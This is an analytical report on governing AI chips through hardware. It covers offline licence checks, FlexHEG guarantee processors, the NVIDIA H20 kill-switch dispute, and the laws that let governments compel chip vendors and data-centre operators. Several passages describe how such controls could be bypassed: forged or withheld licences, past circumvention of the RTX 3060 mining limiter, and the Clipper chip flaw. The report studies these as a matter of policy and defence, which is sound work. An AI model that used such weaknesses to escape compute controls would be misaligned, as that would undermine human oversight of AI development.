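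### Thousands of locks in one chip

Firmware licensing puts the license check in one or a few places. Petrie's 2025 design would instead spread thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout a new chip. Each block has its own counter and controls a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data. Anyone trying to bypass the check would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the nearby circuits that perform these operations.

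A licence-checking block needs about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. Each block has the public key it needs to check licences built into its circuits and stores no secrets, so a cheat who examined the chip would find no secret to copy.

Because the key is permanent, the maker could not repair chips already sold if someone broke the signature method. Petrie therefore suggests mixing blocks that use different methods, including some that rely only on random secrets shared with the licensor. A mistake in the blocks could also stop chips whose owners had valid licences.

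### If the licensor is hacked, coerced or bankrupt

Someone who stole the licensor's key could issue unlimited licences, and the off-switch would no longer stop anyone who had them. In the 2024 design, the thief could also make a licence with an extremely high number, and a chip that accepted it would reject every genuine licence afterwards.

Destroying the key would do more damage than stealing it, because every chip that depended on it would stop once its allowance ran out. Petrie recommends storing encrypted backup keys in several places and issuing licences that last at least several days, to leave time to restore communications after an attack on the licensing service.

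A government could shut down a customer's chips without breaking into any system or changing the firmware, by ordering the licensor not to renew the customer's licences. The chips would stop when their current licences expired, which would take at most a week with one-week licences but might take three months with three-month ones. Shorter licences allow a faster shutdown but also leave honest owners less time to deal with a failure.

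If the organisation issuing licences went bankrupt, chips could stop working even though their owners had done nothing wrong. A second organisation with its own key could then take over, or the chips could fall back to a limited mode that needs no licence. Petrie argues that chip makers could distribute the licence files but should not decide who gets them, since refusing a licence could bring them bad publicity.

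Dividing the authority among several licensors reduces some of these risks. If a chip needs signatures from k of n licensors, a thief must steal k keys to forge a licence, and any n − k + 1 licensors can stop the chip by refusing to sign. With five licensors, the options are as follows.

| Signatures required | Keys needed to forge a licence | Refusals needed to stop the chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
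| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

The last two columns always add up to n + 1, so for a given number of licensors, better protection against forgery means weaker protection against refusal. If every government had to sign, any one of them could switch off every chip by refusing.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A licence can only allow or forbid the use of a chip. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), a proposal commissioned by the UK research agency ARIA, would allow more detailed rules. For example, a chip could run a chatbot freely but need approval to train a very large model.

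Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which would sit between the AI chip and the outside world. The guarantee processor could inspect data and instructions passing in either direction, encrypt what leaves, and sign statements about what the AI chip had done. A developer could then prove that a training run stayed below a certain size without revealing the model.

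The guarantee processor could also enforce rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest that it could block the AI chip unless someone installed a firmware update every three months, so that owners could not ignore new rules. The power to approve updates could belong to the owner alone, to one government or to a group of governments.

Opening the enclosure would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the AI chip by blowing thousands of tiny fuses. This self-destruct circuit would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

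Limiting the size of a training run requires counting each operation only once across the thousands of chips used to train a large model. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip added the incoming total to its own, A would count 5,000 operations instead of 3,000. Petrie and Aarne solve this by attaching a list of each chip's count to the data. When A receives the list, it keeps the highest count for each chip, so it does not count its own work twice.

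A developer could still try to split a large training run into several small ones by passing off earlier results as new data. Petrie and Aarne propose that developers either get an auditor's approval for outside data or wait months before using it.

#### Four ways to build it

| Option | Main advantage | Main drawback | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build it into new AI chips | Hardest to bypass | Needs the chip designer's help and does nothing for existing chips | 3.7 to 7.9 years |
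| Add parts to existing servers | Depends less on the chip designer | Easier to detach | 2 to 4 years if integration is easy |
| Change the firmware of existing parts | Needs no new hardware | Needs the maker's signature, and outsiders can't easily check it | 2 to 4 years if integration is easy |
| Use software with confidential computing | Quickest to start | Can prove what ran but cannot prevent the owner from running something else | Near term |

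The first estimate is that changing the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace older ones in frontier AI work.

For an outside team without much help from chip makers, Petrie and Aarne favour the network card, because data between servers already passes through it and operators can replace it. A BMC module would be easier to swap but is not on the main data path, so an owner could more easily feed it false readings. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a major project would cost $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for its four parts add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not including the work of combining the parts into a working system.

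#### Unsolved engineering problems

Heat makes the enclosure difficult to build. NVIDIA's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so the box must let air or liquid through without leaving an opening for tools. A technician who can open the box to replace a broken part could also tamper with it. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so that a sealed group keeps working after a few failures. They think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today.

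Keeping a full record of the computation is also hard. If 100,000 accelerators each produced 10 kilobytes of records a second, together they would produce a gigabyte every second. The guarantee processors would have to share and summarise the records while the model trained.

Some rules may be impossible to express in hardware. A guarantee processor might detect a search for software flaws, but it could not determine whether the user planned to repair or exploit them.

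### How close these designs are to use

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy rates mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development (R&D), or speculative. "Requires R&D" means the idea is plausible but has no working prototype.

| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Counting a chip's work inside the chip | Requires R&D |
| Licence checks by a security processor | Near-term using existing commercial features; requires R&D for strong resistance to attack |
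| Embedded off-switches | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG | Requires R&D |
| Remote slowing or disabling | Technically requires R&D; politically speculative |
| Joint approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative |

These ratings are more cautious than Petrie's estimate of six months for a sturdy firmware version, partly because they are based on different attackers. Simple firmware could stop an ordinary company from using unlicensed chips long before anyone could build a chip that can withstand attacks by a state with a laboratory.

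In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, and a partial prototype that measured power use already existed. That target now looks unrealistic, given the ratings Ansari gave a year later.

### The H20 dispute

While researchers were openly designing remote switches for AI chips, China accused NVIDIA of having secretly built them into the H20, a Hopper chip designed to meet US limits on exports to China. The US government stopped H20 exports in April 2025 and reversed its decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

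On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA and asked it to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. According to the heise article *Nvidia's response to China*, the regulator accused the company of building in kill switches and extensive tracking. US lawmakers had recently proposed location checks in the Chip Security Act, which neither requires nor forbids kill switches.

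NVIDIA denied the accusation. In the company's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, David Reber Jr. wrote that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He compared a chip with a built-in kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identifies Reber as NVIDIA's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official.

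Neither side published technical evidence. The regulator cited AI experts without naming them, and released no suspicious code, test results or example of a disabled chip. NVIDIA's post contained no source code or independent audit. Nobody has since publicly demonstrated a kill switch in an NVIDIA chip, so the accusation remains unsupported. But outsiders cannot confirm NVIDIA's denial either, because the firmware is closed. Even if the denial is true, NVIDIA could later sign firmware that adds a disabling function.

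#### The Clipper comparison

NVIDIA's post cites the Clipper chip as proof that built-in government access fails. Clipper encrypted telephone calls, and two US agencies each held half of every chip's key. Investigators with legal authority could combine the halves and listen to a call.

To make this possible, the Clipper chip sent an extra block of data that identified its key. Matt Blaze, an AT&T researcher, showed that users could replace this block with a fake one. The receiving chip checked the block with a code of only 16 bits, so a random fake had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing, and a computer could keep trying until one did.

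The flaw let users escape government access, but it did not let criminals listen to calls. Clipper is therefore better evidence that owners can defeat a control they dislike than that hackers will take it over. It more strongly supports NVIDIA's argument about trust, since few customers wanted a product to which the government held a key.

NVIDIA's post distinguishes hardware switches from optional software that the customer controls. NVIDIA now requires some neoclouds to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which weakens that distinction, although the software only monitors chips.

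#### Chinese policy since the summons

After the summons, China pressed companies to buy domestic chips. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another NVIDIA chip made for the Chinese market. Constantin (2026) reported in *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* that by June 2026 the government was drafting a five-year, $295 billion plan for a national network of AI data centres in which 80 per cent of the technology would be Chinese.

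NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in its third quarter of 2026 but had stopped shipping them by November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

Chinese companies also rented NVIDIA chips abroad until the US rule of November 2026 restricted that. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reports that Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on NVIDIA chips in 2027 and might now move up to half of its NVIDIA budget to domestic suppliers. Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes. All three may struggle to find enough chips, because Chinese factories cannot keep up with demand and TSMC has suspended some orders from Chinese designers for advanced chips.

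These plans suggest that the alleged kill switch did not deter China's largest technology companies. They may have doubted the accusation, or decided that access to faster chips was worth the risk. The immediate reason they changed their plans is the US restriction on renting, which can cut off a customer without any special function in the chip.

### What earlier switches achieved

NVIDIA has tried to limit what owners do with its chips. In February 2021 it released the RTX 3060, a gaming graphics card that halved its speed when it detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, because NVIDIA wanted to leave more cards for gamers. NVIDIA said that a secure exchange between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware would stop anyone from removing the limit.

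Within weeks, NVIDIA accidentally removed the limit on some cards by publishing a test driver without it. The company released revised cards, but by August 2021 modified mining programs could reach about 70 per cent of the cards' normal speed. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed. The limit became pointless that September, when Ethereum abandoned mining.

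Offline licensing would avoid one weakness of the mining limiter, which had to recognise mining work that developers learned to disguise. Petrie notes that offline licensing should be simpler to build because it doesn't have to recognise a particular kind of work. FlexHEG rules about training would share the limiter's weakness. Every design could still fail through the other mistake, a genuine signed release that omits the restriction.

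Since 2023, Intel has sold some Xeon server processors with circuits that stay off until the customer pays, under a product called Intel On Demand. Intel then issues a signed file for that particular processor, which checks the file and turns on the feature. This shows that a company can manage chip-specific licences commercially. However, Intel On Demand adds extra features, and owners would have far more reason to attack a licence that could stop the whole processor.

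The Dutch company ASML reportedly has a much stronger remote off switch. It is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that ASML and TSMC could disable the machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan, though nobody has publicly tested this.

If the report is right, ASML has advantages that a chip vendor lacks. Each machine costs well over $100 million and needs regular maintenance from ASML, and ASML knows where each one is. Even if ASML sent no remote command, an invader would struggle to keep the machines running without its parts and engineers. A GPU can work for years in an unknown building without a visit from NVIDIA, so refusing support would be a much weaker threat.

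### Who could misuse the switch

Supporters mainly want to make stolen and smuggled chips useless. If an inspection found that 1,000 chips were missing, a regulator could stop renewing their licences without having to find them. Petrie adds that governments might then allow sales to customers they would otherwise refuse.

Licences could also help states keep an agreement to limit AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes offline licensing as a pause button that would work even after chips are delivered. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which only countries with certified AI regulation could import advanced chips. An expiring licence would extend that condition beyond the sale. It would not affect older chips that lack the mechanism,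 and a country able to make its own chips could leave the agreement by producing unrestricted ones.

NVIDIA argues that any kill switch creates a single point of failure and calls it a "gift to hackers and hostile actors". It points out that its GPUs are in medical scanners, air-traffic systems and self-driving cars. Most of the proposals concern data-centre accelerators, so a government could exempt those products. The objection still matters for hospitals and public services that use AI in the cloud.

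How far the objection applies depends on the design.

| Design | Could one attacker or government stop many chips? | What if the controlling party disappeared? |
|---|---|---|
| Secret function | Yes, if it knew the trigger and could reach the chips | The function would remain |
| Open remote command | Yes, among chips that were online | Chips would keep working |
| Licence from one authority | Yes, once current licences ran out | All chips would eventually stop |
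| Licence from any three of five authorities | Only by blocking three of them | Chips would keep working if three remained |
| FlexHEG used only for proof | Not through its rules, because it enforces none | Chips would keep working |
| Refusal of updates | No | Chips would keep working with unrepaired flaws |

A secret function has the worst combination of risks, and NVIDIA's criticism is most convincing against it. The owner cannot prepare for the function, and anyone who discovers the trigger could use it. It is also useless for enforcing an agreement, because the other parties could not check how it works.

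An open licence has no stop command that a hacker could steal, and owners can see when it expires. Its weak point is the licensing service. Having several independent authorities would make a sudden shutdown less likely, as long as they did not share software or depend on the same government.

Using FlexHEG only for proof avoids giving anyone a switch to turn chips off, but it cannot stop a stolen chip from being used. Petrie and colleagues suggest a compromise in which chips without a valid licence could still do a basic set of permitted tasks, such as running approved models or computing in small groups. This would protect a hospital from a complete shutdown while still preventing a smuggler from training a very large model. The permitted set would have to be almost free of mistakes, because owners could refuse any later update that narrowed it.

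Ansari considers the main obstacle political, because many states would not accept a foreign power being able to disable their computers. A group of licensing governments might be more acceptable, but those governments would first have to agree on who belongs to it and how many signatures a chip needs.

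## What governments can compel vendors and operators to do

A government that can give orders to the company that signs a chip's firmware or runs the data centre does not need a switch inside the chip. These orders are of five kinds: to hand over data, give technical help, build or keep a capability, report flaws, or end service. The law is fairly clear on orders to hand over data or end service, but much less clear on orders to write and sign new firmware, which would give a government the most control over an AI server.

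| Demand | Law | Who receives the order, and from whom | Secrecy | Right of challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | US Stored Communications Act, amended by the CLOUD Act | Communication and cloud providers; from a judge, for most contents | A court can forbid the provider to tell the customer | Motion to a court |
| Data and help in collecting it | US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), section 702 | Communication service providers; from the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence | Classified | A special court that sits in secret |
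| Technical help | US All Writs Act | Anyone closely enough connected with a case; from a federal judge | Sometimes sealed | Ordinary courts |
| Capability | UK Investigatory Powers Act 2016 | Telecommunications operators, a broad class; from a minister, with a judicial commissioner's approval | The company needs permission to reveal the order | Review by the minister, then a tribunal |
| Capability | Australian Telecommunications Act 1997 | Communication providers and makers of equipment and components; from the Attorney-General | Up to five years in prison for disclosure | Assessment by an expert and a retired judge, then courts |
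| Help of any kind | Chinese National Intelligence Law | Any organisation or citizen; from intelligence agencies | A duty to keep intelligence secrets | Complaint to a higher authority |
| Flaw reports | Chinese rules of 2021 | Makers of network products in China; to the industry ministry | Limits on publishing flaws or sharing them abroad | Little in practice |
| Flaw reports | EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products sold in the EU; to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Authorities can delay sharing a report | Ordinary courts |
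| End of service | US sanctions | US companies and citizens; from the president and the Treasury | Usually public | Request for a licence or removal from the list, then courts |

### Data held abroad

In 2013 a US judge ordered Microsoft to hand over emails that it stored in Ireland. Microsoft refused, and in 2016 an appeals court ruled that US law did not reach data in another country. Congress changed the law by passing the CLOUD Act in March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court. The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2018) now requires a provider to disclose data "within such provider's possession, custody, or control", whether it is "located within or outside of the United States". A US company that rents out GPUs in Malaysia therefore has the same duty to disclose data as one that rents them out in Texas.

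Congress wrote these rules with email and stored files in mind, but they cover any "remote computing service", which means storage or processing offered to the public. Renting out GPUs fits that description. The rules cover what a customer sends to the service and anything "created by means of computer processing" of it, so they seem to cover model weights that a developer uploads, and probably weights that it trains on the rented server. No court is known to have ruled on either point.

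With a warrant, investigators can get the contents without telling the customer. The provider can challenge the warrant on the usual grounds, and the CLOUD Act adds a narrow one for conflicts with foreign law. To use it, the provider must object within 14 days, the customer must be neither a US person nor a US resident, and the disclosure must risk breaking the law of a country that has a data-sharing agreement with the United States under the Act. Britain and Australia have such agreements. If the conflict is with another country's law, the provider has to rely on older judge-made rules about respect for foreign law, which the Act leaves in place.

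Microsoft's legal director in France told a French Senate inquiry in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's consent. He added that no such transfer had ever happened.

The Act does not require providers to be able to decrypt the data they hold. If an operator's tenants use confidential computing, the operator may have only encrypted data to hand over, unless it uses a known attack on that protection.

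The EU has adopted rules with a similar reach. According to the Government of Ireland, the EU's electronic evidence package applies to service providers, including cloud hosting providers, that have users in the EU, wherever the provider is based.

### Section 702 and data centres

Section 702 lets US intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of US companies. A special court approves the programme's procedures once a year rather than each target. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). A company receives an order called a directive, which can demand "all information, facilities, or assistance" necessary for the collection. That wording could cover a BMC login as well as a copy of a customer's files.

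Until 2024 it was unclear whether the law covered data centres. Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, told colleagues that a company had refused a directive because the company did not meet the legal definition of a communication service provider, and had won in court. The Brennan Center (2024) and 24 other groups quoted his account in a letter to the government and cited a *New York Times* report that the case concerned data centres for cloud computing.

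Congress responded in April 2024 by widening the definition to include any other service provider with "access to equipment that is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications, as the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains. Congress excluded homes, restaurants, community facilities and public accommodation such as hotels.

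The change matters for AI servers because a company can have access to equipment without access to data. A landlord that only provides space and power, or a contractor that repairs servers, might now qualify. The Brennan Center's letter argued that the definition covered almost any US business, since nearly all have phones, computers or wifi routers. The government promised in writing to apply the definition only to the type of provider in the court case, but the letter pointed out that this promise would not bind later governments. In testimony in January, Goitein (2026) still objected that the law covered a "dizzying range" of companies and organisations.

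Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Congress first extended it by ten days, according to CBS News' *Trump signs short-term FISA extension*, and then to 12 June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026). It was automatically repealed when that date passed without another extension.

Collection has continued anyway, because the court had reportedly approved a year of surveillance in March and the law keeps existing orders and directives in force until they expire. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that companies can still challenge a directive, can still be held in contempt for disobeying the court's orders, and are still protected from lawsuits if they comply. The Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. After that, without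 a new law, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target.

*Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) described an effort to revive section 702 through the annual defence bill. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include it. One bill would restore the law unchanged, with the wide definition. Another would narrow the definition and require a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications. The warrant rule would protect only US persons, so it would not help a foreign AI developer.

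### The 2016 order to write and sign firmware

The Stored Communications Act and section 702 are mainly about obtaining data. The best-known attempt to make a company write and sign new low-level software relied on the All Writs Act of 1789. The Act lets federal courts issue orders they need to exercise their own authority, as long as the orders are "agreeable to the usages and principles of law", as quoted in the Lowell Milken Institute's *All Writs Act Handout* (2016). In 1977 the Supreme Court used it to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled.

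In December 2015 two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered one attacker's work phone, an iPhone 5C, and had a warrant to search it. But the phone was locked with a passcode. It made users wait longer and longer between guesses, and it could erase its data after ten wrong ones.

On 16 February 2016 a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California ordered Apple to help. The government had applied that same day, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, and Apple had no chance to respond first. *Apple fights back to protect consumer privacy* explains that Apple was to provide a special version of the phone's operating system. This version had to do three things:

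- bypass the automatic erasure;
- let the FBI submit guesses electronically instead of typing them;
- remove the added delays between guesses.

The phone would still take about 80 milliseconds to check each guess, so a computer could try all 10,000 four-digit passcodes in less than 14 minutes.

The FBI might have been able to write such software itself, but the phone would run only software that Apple had signed. The order therefore required Apple to provide a signed file that would run from the phone's temporary memory without changing its stored operating system. Apple had to include the phone's unique number in the file so that it would work only on that phone. The order allowed Apple to load the file at its own premises and give the FBI remote access to the phone.

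Apple asked the court to cancel the order. It estimated that the work would take six to ten people two to four weeks, and argued that Congress had chosen not to give the government this power. It also argued that writing code is speech, so the order would violate the First Amendment by forcing the company to say something it disagreed with. The government replied that it wanted access to only one phone and that Apple's own design had made its help necessary.

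The government mentioned in a footnote that Apple could instead hand over its source code and signing key and let the FBI do the work. It had not asked for this because it thought the request would be "less palatable to Apple". Handing them over would have been far worse for customers, because the FBI could then have signed software for any iPhone.

In 2013 the FBI had already obtained an order for the private keys of Lavabit, an encrypted email service that Edward Snowden used. The keys protected the traffic of all Lavabit's customers. The owner eventually handed them over and closed the service. An appeals court upheld a contempt ruling against him in 2014, but did not decide whether the government could demand the keys, because he had not raised his main objections in time.

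#### What the courts left open

No court ruled on Apple's objections in the San Bernardino case. The day before the hearing in March 2016, the government asked for a delay because someone had offered another way into the phone. A week later it said the method had worked, and the court cancelled the order.

A judge in Brooklyn refused a similar request in a drug case, even though Apple could already extract data from that phone's older operating system and did not need to write a new one (Orenstein, 2016, *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc*). ZwillGen's *NY Magistrate Rejects DOJ Request to Compel Apple to Extract iPhone Data* (2016) summarises his conclusion that forcing Apple to do this work against its will was not "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". The government appealed, but then somebody gave it the passcode, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In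 re Order Requiring Apple Inc*, and no higher court decided the question.

The two rulings conflict, and neither binds other judges. Orenstein's opinion is the better guide to the arguments because he heard both sides. The Congressional Research Service's *Court-Ordered Access to Smart Phones* identified two tests for a future case: whether the order would unreasonably burden the company, and whether it would be consistent with what Congress intended. The first test might favour the government in a firmware case, since a few weeks' work is a small expense for a large chip maker. The damage to customers' trust could be much greater, but it is unclear how much weight a court would give it.

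### Britain's technical capability notices

British law explicitly grants the power that the FBI sought under a 1789 statute. Under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act, a minister can give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to build or keep the means to help with future warrants. The notice can include obligations for the "removal by a relevant operator of electronic protection" that the operator has applied. A minister can also give a notice to a company outside the United Kingdom.

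The Swiss Institute of Comparative Law (2025) describes the UK's legal framework as designed to cover a broad range of providers. The framework very likely covers a cloud company with British customers. It is doubtful that it covers a company that only designs chips, although the company's online services might qualify.

Separate warrants for "equipment interference", the legal term for hacking, can require a telecommunications operator to help. These are the British orders closest to a demand to change firmware on a particular server. In 2024 Parliament added a power to require some companies to notify the government before making changes that would reduce its access. A cloud company under such an order might have to give notice before strengthening its encryption.

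The best-known notice concerned Apple's Advanced Data Protection. This optional feature keeps the encryption keys for iCloud accounts on users' devices, so Apple cannot read those accounts even when served with a warrant. Apple withdrew the feature from British users in February 2025, after receiving the notice. It also brought a claim in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that handles surveillance cases.

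The British government wanted even the existence of Apple's claim kept secret. The tribunal refused in April 2025 and named the parties. In August, the US Director of National Intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand, but according to the *Financial Times*, Britain issued a new order in September. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026. The three judges give this history in their ruling of 19 November 2026 (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026).

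In that ruling, the tribunal confirmed that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice" (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). The government had refused to confirm or deny this for almost two years. The judges said that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about the notice (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*).

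The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and its contents remain secret. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027, which will also cover a claim by the campaign group Privacy International and others. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that users outside Britain could still turn on the feature on 21 November.

The secrecy rules also limited what Apple could tell its own government. Two members of Congress wrote to the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the US Attorney General and vice president but had forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress. A chip vendor under a similar notice might be unable to warn its customers or most of its own government.

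When Apple withdrew the feature, British users could at least see that something had changed. A cloud company could likewise stop offering confidential computing in Britain. If it complied quietly instead, tenants might notice only if the change appeared in an attestation report.

### Australia's bar on systemic weakness

Australia's 2018 law gives the government three levels of power. It can request voluntary help, issue a technical assistance notice that compels a company to give help it can already provide, or issue a technical capability notice that requires the company to build something new. The law explicitly covers makers of components for communications equipment if the components are likely to be used in Australia, so it applies to chip vendors more clearly than the British law does.

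The law does not let any of these orders force a company to build a "systemic weakness" into a form of electronic protection, or prevent it from repairing one. A systemic weakness is one that "affects a whole class of technology", but the term excludes a weakness selectively introduced into technology connected with a particular person. The ban expressly covers building a new ability to decrypt data. It also covers a selective weakness that would be likely to endanger the security of other people's information.

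For firmware, much would depend on whether the change could spread to other machines. An order to sign a backdoor that every H100 would accept would almost certainly break the rule. An order for firmware that runs on only one server, like the file the FBI sought for one iPhone, might not. But a rented server can hold several customers' data, and a stolen copy of the firmware could help an attacker find ways into other machines. No court is known to have ruled on where this limit lies.

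### China's duty to assist

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, passed in 2017, requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts in accordance with law" (in a common English translation) and to keep any intelligence secrets they learn. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for such help. People who obstruct the agencies' work can face up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction is a crime.

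Lawyers disagree about how far this duty extends. In a 2018 opinion for Huawei, the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun argued that Chinese law did not let the authorities make equipment makers plant backdoors. The firm relied partly on the words "in accordance with law" and on Article 8, which requires intelligence work to respect the rights of individuals and organisations. Huawei also argued that the law did not apply to its subsidiaries abroad.

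Donald Clarke, a US scholar of Chinese law, replied in 2019 that this analysis missed the main issue. In his view, a Chinese company could not realistically refuse the authorities and expect a court to protect it, whatever the statute says. Jeremy Daum, who runs the translation site China Law Translate, thinks critics exaggerate the text of Article 7, but also that the text matters little because the state has other ways to pressure a company.

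Clarke's and Daum's arguments are more useful than a close reading of one article. Other Chinese laws are more specific than that article. In certain kinds of investigation, the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give police and state security agencies technical support, and the Counter-Terrorism Law requires telecommunications and internet companies to help with decryption. A data-centre operator in China would have little basis for refusing. It is less clear whether a Chinese-owned data centre in another country could refuse.

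A customer of Huawei's Ascend servers therefore cannot rely on the courts to block a Chinese government order to alter the firmware. None of this is evidence that China has ordered a company to alter AI server firmware.

### Reporting flaws to the state

A government can also gain access to servers by learning about their flaws before they are fixed. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products, including hardware, to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. The report must name the affected product and versions and describe the flaw's technical features and effects. The rules also restrict publishing a flaw before a fix is available, and forbid sharing details of unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

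The ministry enforces such duties. In December 2021 it suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months. An Alibaba engineer had found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used software package, and reported it to the American developers, but the ministry was not told promptly enough.

*Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 Atlantic Council report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, found that flaw reports can pass from the ministry's system to bodies linked to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rules had probably contributed to an increase in Chinese attacks that used previously unknown flaws. Neither has publicly traced a particular attack to a particular flaw report, but the Ministry of State Security has the opportunity and a reason to use these reports.

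China's reporting rules can affect servers in other countries because many brands share firmware. If AMI privately warns its customers about a flaw in its BMC firmware so that they can prepare updates, a server builder in China that receives the warning may have to report the flaw to the government within two days. The government could then know about the flaw months before operators elsewhere have installed a fix.

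The EU's duty looks similar but starts later, once attackers are already exploiting a flaw. The Cyber Resilience Act has required makers to report such flaws since 11 September 2026.

| | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the clock | Learning of a flaw | Learning that someone is actively exploiting a flaw |
| First report | Within 2 days | Within 24 hours |
| Later reports | Further details as needed | More detail within 72 hours; final report within 14 days of a fix |
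| Recipient | Industry ministry | National response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA |
| Main risk | The state learns of flaws that no attacker has used | A leak reveals flaws that at least one attacker already knows |

The EU's higher threshold makes the reports less useful to a spy agency, because another attacker has already found the flaw. Some risk remains, because a fix may not exist after 24 hours and the report goes to several authorities, though the national team can delay passing it on for security reasons. The duty also applies to products sold before the Act, so it covers GPUs and BMCs already in European data centres if someone exploits a flaw in them. CVE-2024-54085, the AMI flaw that attackers were using in 2025, would have required a report if the duty had been in effect then.

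### Ending service

A sanctions order requires a company to stop dealing with particular foreign countries, companies or people. The main US law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, lets the president block transactions with them during a declared emergency. Deliberate violations can bring up to 20 years in prison. Export controls can have a similar effect, because firmware is software and a company may need a licence to send it to a listed customer.

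These laws have interrupted updates before. When the United States restricted trade with Huawei in May 2019, US suppliers needed licences for software as well as parts. The Commerce Department then issued a temporary licence that allowed updates for existing Huawei phones and networks, because the government recognised that an immediate halt would endanger those already using the equipment, including rural US telephone companies. The temporary licence expired in August 2020.

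In 2024 the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States, and from updating existing copies after 29 September. Shortly before that deadline, many US customers found that Kaspersky's software had removed itself and installed another company's product. A vendor that can push updates can therefore make large changes to its customers' machines before a ban takes effect.

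Vendors sometimes stop service before the law clearly requires it, so a customer's access can depend as much on the vendor's caution as on the exact wording of sanctions. In July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft, a US company, cut off Nayara's email and other services in India, where EU sanctions do not apply. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

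### A US chip vendor told to sign special firmware

Suppose the FBI has a warrant to search a rented AI server and wants NVIDIA to sign GPU firmware that copies model weights out of the GPU's memory. A federal judge can require some help from a company that is not a suspect, and NVIDIA could challenge the order. No US statute expressly requires a chip maker to write or sign firmware for investigators.

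Apple's cases left open whether the All Writs Act is enough to compel a vendor to help. NVIDIA could make Apple's arguments about burden, speech and the intent of Congress. It could also argue that it is further removed from the case than Apple was, because a second company owns the server and a third rents it.

FISA lets the government compel assistance in secret, and section 702 is not the only provision it could use. An older part of the law, which the 2026 repeal did not affect, lets a judge order a landlord, custodian "or other specified person" to give technical assistance with surveillance of a foreign power or its agent. A government lawyer could argue that "other specified person" includes a chip vendor. NVIDIA could answer that Congress meant people who already provide a service to the target. There is no known public ruling on this question.

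Investigators would also need a way to install the signed firmware. The FBI had the iPhone in its possession, but to install firmware on a GPU in a working data centre, investigators would need to seize the server or get the operator's help. If they cut the power while seizing the server, they would lose the weights in the GPU's memory.

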